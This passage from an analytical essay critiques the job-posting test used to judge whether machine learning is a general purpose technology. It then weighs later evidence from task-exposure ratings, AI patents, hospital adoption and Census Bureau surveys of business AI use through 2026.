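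Data science ranks above machine learning on all four measures, and data mining ranks above it on three. In a single list of all 21 technologies, machine learning would rank ninth for wide use, second for the number of research postings, sixth for research share and fourth for the spread of research. Data science would rank fourth, first, fifth and second on the same measures.

In the abstract, Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that machine learning "and related data science technologies" are, as a cluster, relatively likely to be general purpose, though the paper's title mentions only machine learning. They compare the cluster to nineteenth-century machine tools, which the historian Nathan Rosenberg had studied as a major technological change involving many related inventions. In the 2021 draft, they explain that they single out machine learning because economists and the press were already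 discussing it.

How much this matters depends on why the postings overlap. Nearly two thirds of data science postings in 2019 did not ask for machine learning, which suggests that "data science" is not mostly another name for it. If it were, the question of whether machine learning could be a general purpose technology would have the same answer under either name. One posting in the paper, for a human resources analyst at Fluke Networks, lists data science, Microsoft Excel and "cost per hire" among its skills. Firms that post such jobs want people who can work with data, and they may have wanted them with or without recent advances in machine learning.

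Business intelligence gives a stronger reason for the same doubt. It already had 221,120 postings and a Gini coefficient of 0.48 in 2010, so part of the cluster's breadth predates the deep learning boom that prompted the question.

Which technologies belong in the cluster is also a matter of judgement. The cluster includes business intelligence but not cloud computing, although by 2019 cloud computing appeared in 19% of machine learning postings and business intelligence in only 10%. Cloud computing was also the skill most often listed with big data. Goldfarb and colleagues give no cut-off for membership, and they do not pool the six sets of postings to measure the cluster as a whole.

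### Telecommunications as a yardstick

To find a threshold, the authors would need postings from the years when an accepted general purpose technology was emerging. Their data start in 2010, and their closest example is telecommunications, which they describe as an established general purpose technology.

In 2010 telecommunications had a Gini coefficient of 0.56, with 4,044 research postings, a research share of 1.7% and a research Gini coefficient of 0.67. Machine learning in 2019 was less widely used but did better on all three research measures. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as a hint that machine learning might qualify as a general purpose technology. They caution against a strong conclusion, because telecommunications in 2010 was probably more mature than machine learning in 2019. A mature technology may need fewer researchers, so the comparison probably favors machine learning.

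The evidence that telecommunications is a general purpose technology is weaker than the comparison requires. Goldfarb and colleagues cite, among other works, *ICT as a general-purpose technology* by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2016), a study of American industries from 1977 to 2005. It found that investment in information and communication technology helped technological progress after a lag and was associated with lower productivity during a transition period. But the study treated computers, software and communications as one technology, so it cannot show that telecommunications would qualify alone. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite Petralia, whose main modern example likewise combines computers and communications. However, they report in their draft that Petralia's data for 2005 to 2010 showed telecommunications as relatively likely to be a general purpose technology.

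If telecommunications qualifies as a general purpose technology with a research share below 2%, then a high share isn't necessary, and machine learning's 13% is weak evidence that it qualifies too. If a high share is essential, telecommunications fails the test despite being the yardstick. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis say they know of no formal literature on whether the number of researchers or their proportion matters for ongoing improvement. They therefore accept either, so telecommunications and cloud computing remain candidates.

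Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis say that only telecommunications stood out in 2010, and that none of the six data technologies had all the features of a general purpose technology. It is hard to see why telecommunications was a candidate but business intelligence was not. Compared with telecommunications, business intelligence had a lower Gini coefficient (0.48), nearly as many research postings (3,302), a similar research share (1.5%) and a similar research Gini coefficient (0.69).

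### What the research postings can support

Most of the evidence that machine learning is a general purpose technology comes from the research measures, but these measures cannot distinguish researchers who improve a technology from those who only use it.

Some of the sample postings that Goldfarb and colleagues print are poor evidence even that anyone is inventing things with the technology they illustrate. The sample research job for telecommunications is a decision analyst at Huntington National Bank, with listed skills that include direct mail and retail industry knowledge. The one for radio-frequency identification is a biological threat analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Neither job seems likely to improve the technology.

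Goldfarb and colleagues treat research hiring only as a necessary condition, so they barely test the leading candidates for ongoing improvement. They note in the draft that people were still filing patents and publishing papers on every technology in the study, but this doesn't distinguish the candidates either.

### Whether the answer came early enough

Goldfarb and colleagues concede that if they had run their test in 2010, machine learning would not have looked widely used enough to be a general purpose technology. They explain that it was too early. The commercial promise of deep learning became clear only with the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in image recognition.

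The 2010 ranks support the method more than this suggests. Fourteen of the 16 ranked technologies had postings that year, and among them machine learning ranked seventh on wide use and third on each of the three research measures. Its average rank was 4, compared with 3.5 for telecommunications and 3.75 for robotics. The ranking therefore already placed machine learning near the top two years before the breakthrough. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis missed this because they read the 2010 figures mainly as absolute values, whereas they relied on ranks for their 2019 conclusion. However, a manager in 2010 would have had no reason to prefer machine learning to robotics, and machine learning research jobs were still concentrated in a few industries.

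By 2019 many economists already thought that machine learning was a general purpose technology. Brynjolfsson had called this "clear" in 2018 in *What Can Machine Learning Do?*, an invited talk to machine learning researchers. The test's result matched that view, which is reassuring but does not show that the test can identify a general purpose technology in advance. It also cannot find a technology that everyone has overlooked, because the candidates come from Gartner's lists of technologies that were already attracting attention.

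Goldfarb and colleagues expect that more years of postings would let researchers study a technology's trajectory as well as its rank, and see what an established general purpose technology looked like in its early years. They also suggest adding data on start-ups, venture capital, news coverage and online searches.

### Postings, hires and use

The quantum computing figures show that postings can be a poor measure of how much a technology is actually used. In 2019, 87% of quantum computing postings came from professional and technical services, and 74% also asked for internet of things skills, an odd pairing for people who build quantum computers. One posting printed in the paper, for a security and compliance consultant at IBM, lists both technologies among the skills. Many of these postings probably reflect what consultancies wanted to sell.

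There is reason to think that postings usually reflect more than talk. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Measuring Technology Adoption* describes research by Atalay and Sarada that uses job advertisements to follow technologies in their earliest stages. Firms that adopted emerging technologies tended to perform better in the long run than firms that did not. Stronger firms may simply adopt more, but this pattern would be surprising if the advertisements did not reflect real adoption.

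*Artificial intelligence and jobs* (2022) finds that AI vacancies grew rapidly between 2010 and 2018, and that the growth came from workplaces whose staff did tasks that AI could perform. As those workplaces adopted AI, they hired fewer people for non-AI jobs and changed the skills they asked for. Employers were evidently changing their hiring plans as well as the wording of their postings, although the evidence again comes from vacancies. The effects on employment and wages across whole occupations and industries were still too small to detect.

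## Later evidence on whether AI is a general purpose technology

Slow hiring up to 2019 was also critics' best argument against calling AI a general purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) called the label premature and thought it would probably prove wrong.

### The objection that AI is a system

Vannuccini and Prytkova relied on a distinction Bekar and colleagues drew in 2018 between a technology with many uses and one that is widely used. AI had many uses, but few industries relied on it heavily. In 2019, employers in the American information sector asked for AI skills in 2.4% of job postings, the highest share of any sector. In nearly half of the 20 sectors, the share was below 0.5%. In a government survey about 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning.

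The Gini coefficient in the job-posting test measures how evenly demand for machine learning is spread across industries, but not how large that demand is. If one job in a thousand in every industry required machine learning, the coefficient would be the same as if one job in ten did. Machine learning postings were probably less than 1% of all postings in 2019, so the technology could be spreading evenly across industries and still be marginal in all of them.

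However, low use is weak evidence that a young technology is not general purpose. In the same survey, 1.3% of firms were using or testing robotics, which ranked above machine learning for wide use in the job-posting test. Vannuccini and Prytkova concede that AI adoption is "a moving frontier", and adoption has grown a lot since 2017.

They also argue, without relying on adoption figures, that AI is a large technical system, a term that historians and sociologists of technology use for networks such as railways and energy supply. AI needs algorithms, computing hardware and data, which come from different industries and improve at different speeds. Makers of self-driving cars want more accurate algorithms and faster chips that use less power. Drug companies want algorithms they can explain, and medical data that privacy rules make hard to obtain. The theory of general purpose technologies describes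 one core technology that exchanges improvements with many users, whereas in AI several core technologies do this at once, and the slowest to improve can hold up the rest.

They also apply a criterion from Bekar and colleagues, that a general purpose technology has no close substitutes. They argue that AI fails this criterion because most firms could return to older software or human workers.

A technology can be both a large technical system and a general purpose technology, which weakens this argument. Vannuccini and Prytkova's examples of large technical systems include energy supply and telecommunications. Electricity is the standard example of a general purpose technology, and Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used telecommunications as their established case. Electricity also depended on generators, wires and motors that improved at different speeds. The criterion about substitutes would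 have excluded electricity for decades, while factories could still run on steam.

The system view is more useful for identifying what the job-posting test leaves out. Postings for machine learning skills mostly track people who work with algorithms, so they reveal little about shortages of chips or data, which could slow the whole technology. In the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2024) keep the system view and compare AI to the internet.

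### Rating tasks instead of counting jobs

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the debate turned to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) argued in *GPTs are GPTs* that these models were general purpose technologies. They cited the job-posting paper and went further, arguing that even a subset of machine learning meets the criteria by itself. The first "GPTs" in the title stands for generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, had co-written the opening chapter of the 2019 NBER volume.

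They started from a database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 American occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needed by at least half with no loss of quality. A task was "directly exposed" if ChatGPT alone could do this, and went into a second category if someone would first have to build extra software on top of the model. The raters were the authors, annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

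About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. With extra software, the figure rose to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. When Eloundou and colleagues gave half weight to the tasks that needed extra software, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

The human raters and GPT-4 produced nearly the same total for direct exposure, but they often chose different tasks. They agreed on 80.8% of ratings, but even two raters who each picked 15% of tasks at random would agree on about 75% (0.85² + 0.15²). The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when tasks that needed extra software also counted as exposed.

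Eloundou and colleagues say they were mainly testing whether the effects would be pervasive. For ongoing improvement, they point to the models' rising exam scores. For innovation by users, they point to the jump from 15% to around half of all tasks once extra software is available. That jump is an estimate of what firms could build. They give a few examples of what firms had built, such as a legal research tool and GitHub's coding assistant, but don't measure how common such products were.

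Even for pervasiveness, the ratings measure potential, so they are available before firms have adopted anything. But no other technology went through the same ratings. Spreadsheets or web search might also have halved the time for some tasks in most occupations, so it is hard to tell how unusual 80% is.

### Patents under four definitions, and the OECD's assessment

The 2025 version of *Measuring artificial intelligence* compares four definitions of an AI patent and examines whether AI looks like a general purpose technology under each. Two are the keyword and patent office definitions. A third covers patents that cite scientific papers on AI, and the fourth, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, combines keywords with patent classes.

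The four definitions produce groups of between 54,000 and 595,000 American patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Only 1.37% of the 732,000 patents in at least one group are in all four. That figure overstates the disagreement, because the keyword group is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded about 7%. Still, fewer than one in five patents in the keyword group are in all three of the others.

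All four groups of patents nevertheless look like a general purpose technology. Each grew by an average of 12% to 15% a year and spread into more technological classes. In the 2010s, patenting sped up under two of the definitions but slowed under the patent office's definition and the one based on scientific citations.

So the overall verdict does not depend on the definition. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because it has no threshold and growth and diversity count in AI's favour at almost any level. The comparison with other patents is less clear. American patents as a whole score higher on the generality index than any of the AI groups, as expected of a collection that covers every field, but all four AI groups have a higher average number of classes citing each patent. Biochemistry and climate technology also do well on both measures, so a high score is not unique to AI.

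In the OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, published in June, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) reviewed the theory and early evidence on all three criteria. They concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had "considerable potential" to qualify, although productivity gains might take time.

PPC Land, a trade news site, describes their evidence. Generative AI patents covered 21 areas between 2000 and 2023, including 32,780 patents in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. The computing power used to train AI models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and the models' test scores had risen. More than 80% of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and the citations came from a wider range of fields than the patents covered.

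This support is less independent than it appears. The assessment's case for wide use relies partly on the 80% and 19% estimates from *GPTs are GPTs*. Only 8% of firms across OECD countries had actually adopted AI in 2023. The test scores are better evidence of improvement than training compute, which measures what developers put into their models. The citation results come closest to testing whether users innovate, but they would be more informative if compared with the same figures for other software patents. They also cover patents only up to 2020, before most firms had access to a chatbot.

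### Hospitals, where the measures disagree

Estimates of AI adoption in hospitals depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020) used the same source of job postings as in their later paper and found that under 3% of hospitals had posted any job requiring AI skills between 2015 and 2018.

Brookings' *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?* gives the counts behind this result. Only 126 of 4,556 hospitals had posted a job that called for AI skills, and these jobs made up 1,479 of the hospitals' 1.84 million postings. Across health care and social assistance the rate was one posting in 1,850, lower than in any other industry except construction. In the information industry it was more than one in 100. Even the few health care postings counted as AI jobs are doubtful examples, since they include jobs for cardiac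 sonographers and respiratory therapists.

The article attributes slow AI adoption in health care to algorithms that doctors can't interpret, medical records that hospitals can't easily pool, strict regulation and the incentives of the people in charge. Hospitals more likely to have professional managers advertised more clinical and administrative AI jobs than those more likely to have doctors in charge. Doctors may have seen AI as a threat to their work or understood its limitations better than managers did. Either way, an industry can be slow to adopt a technology for reasons largely unrelated to how general the technology is.

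In *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*, Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025) returned to the subject using three other data sources: a survey by the American Hospital Association, employment records, and publications by hospital researchers. A later study, described in TechTarget's *Survey*, used the association's 2024 survey to look at generative AI in electronic health records.

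| Evidence that a hospital has adopted AI | Period of the data | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| It posted a job requiring AI skills | 2015–2018 | Under 3% |
| Its researchers published on AI | Up to 2022 | 8% |
| It employed people with AI skills | Up to 2022 | 14% |
| It reported using AI in its operations | Up to 2022 | 27% |
| It was an early adopter of generative AI in health records | 2024 | 31.5% |

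Later dates explain some of the increase down the table, but the 8%, 14% and 27% come from a single study. A hospital that buys staff-scheduling software may not need an AI specialist, and a teaching hospital can publish on AI without using it to treat patients. If the employment and survey figures cover the same hospitals, at least 13% of hospitals used AI but had no staff with recognised AI skills, so a test based on hiring would miss them.

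Researchers can also get different answers from the same survey. Abdul Baten's *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* used the association's 2022 data and found that 18.7% of hospitals had adopted some form of AI. The sources agree more on which hospitals adopt AI. Goldfarb and colleagues found more adoption in larger hospitals and metropolitan areas, as the 2020 study had.

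### Business use in 2026

The best official figures on AI use in American industry come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. In 2023, 3.8% of businesses used AI to produce goods and services, with the information sector far ahead at 13.8% (Census Bureau, *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, 2023). By late 2025 the overall share had reached about 10% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

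In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to its use in any business function, so the results before and after the change are not comparable. The reported share rose to about 18% with the new question. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December to early May. It had risen to 24.6% by the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied.

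AI use still varies widely by industry. In the Bureau's May figures, as summarised by the website Your AI Reference (2026), 39.7% of businesses in information and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. The information sector's rate was about twice the national rate, down from 3.6 times in 2023. Part of this change may come from the new question, but the smaller gap suggests that AI use has become more even across industries as it has grown.

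Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Bureau's figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026.

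Firm size explains some of the gap. Most American businesses are very small, and a shop with three employees counts as much as a large company in the Bureau's overall figure. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts October 2026 data in which 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI.

By any of these figures, AI is now far more widely used than when Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote, but their point about shallow use has held up better. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

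Weak productivity figures this early are only weak evidence that AI is not a general purpose technology, and wide use is little evidence that it is one unless users also innovate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare the light bulb with longer-lasting sources of growth. The light bulb spread almost everywhere and permanently raised output per hour, but its effect on growth faded once the market was saturated. Its adoption figures would have looked much like those of a general purpose technology.

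### Whether postings still track adoption

The 2019 postings predicted fairly well which industries would use AI most, but they missed some important ones. Information, professional services and finance had the highest shares of AI postings. They were also among the heaviest users of AI in the Bureau's data for November 2025 to February 2026, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Construction was near the bottom in both datasets.

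Manufacturing tied for fourth in the share of job postings that mentioned AI skills, but is now in the lower half of sectors for AI use. Education has moved from the middle to the leading group. Health care was among the lower sectors in the postings, with AI skills in 0.2% of them, but by autumn 2026 its rate of use was 27.6%, above the national average. That figure also covers clinics and social services, so it doesn't show that hospitals have caught up.

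The comparison is rough, because the postings data cover jobs and the survey covers businesses. But the pattern makes sense if using AI no longer requires a specialist. A manufacturer that wants robots to recognise parts probably has to hire someone who understands machine learning. A teacher or a clinic receptionist can use a chatbot without that expertise, so their employer has no reason to advertise a job.

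Employers at first listed internet skills in job postings and later took them for granted, but they may never list chatbot use, or may list it under names that the "machine learning" cluster doesn't include. Postings are therefore a much poorer measure of how widely AI is used than they were in 2019.

Firms still need technical staff to build software on top of the model for tasks in Eloundou and colleagues' second category. But a hospital can buy that software, and then the software company posts the job. If many industries bought their AI this way, postings could become more concentrated in the information sector even as use spread. The Gini coefficient would then rise, which under the job-posting test would be evidence against AI being a general purpose technology.

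The research postings may remain more reliable evidence. A drug company that wants to develop its own models for designing molecules still has to recruit people who can do it, and its job advertisements would be evidence of an application sector trying to innovate. Those advertisements would not reflect chemists already on its staff who start using a language model.

Researchers can now use the Bureau's survey to measure how widely AI is used, instead of inferring adoption from hiring. But the survey's AI questions don't show how AI compares with robotics or cloud computing, and the case for machine learning in 2019 rested on such a comparison. The government survey about 2017 asked firms about several technologies at once, and repeating it would let researchers rank those technologies by use.
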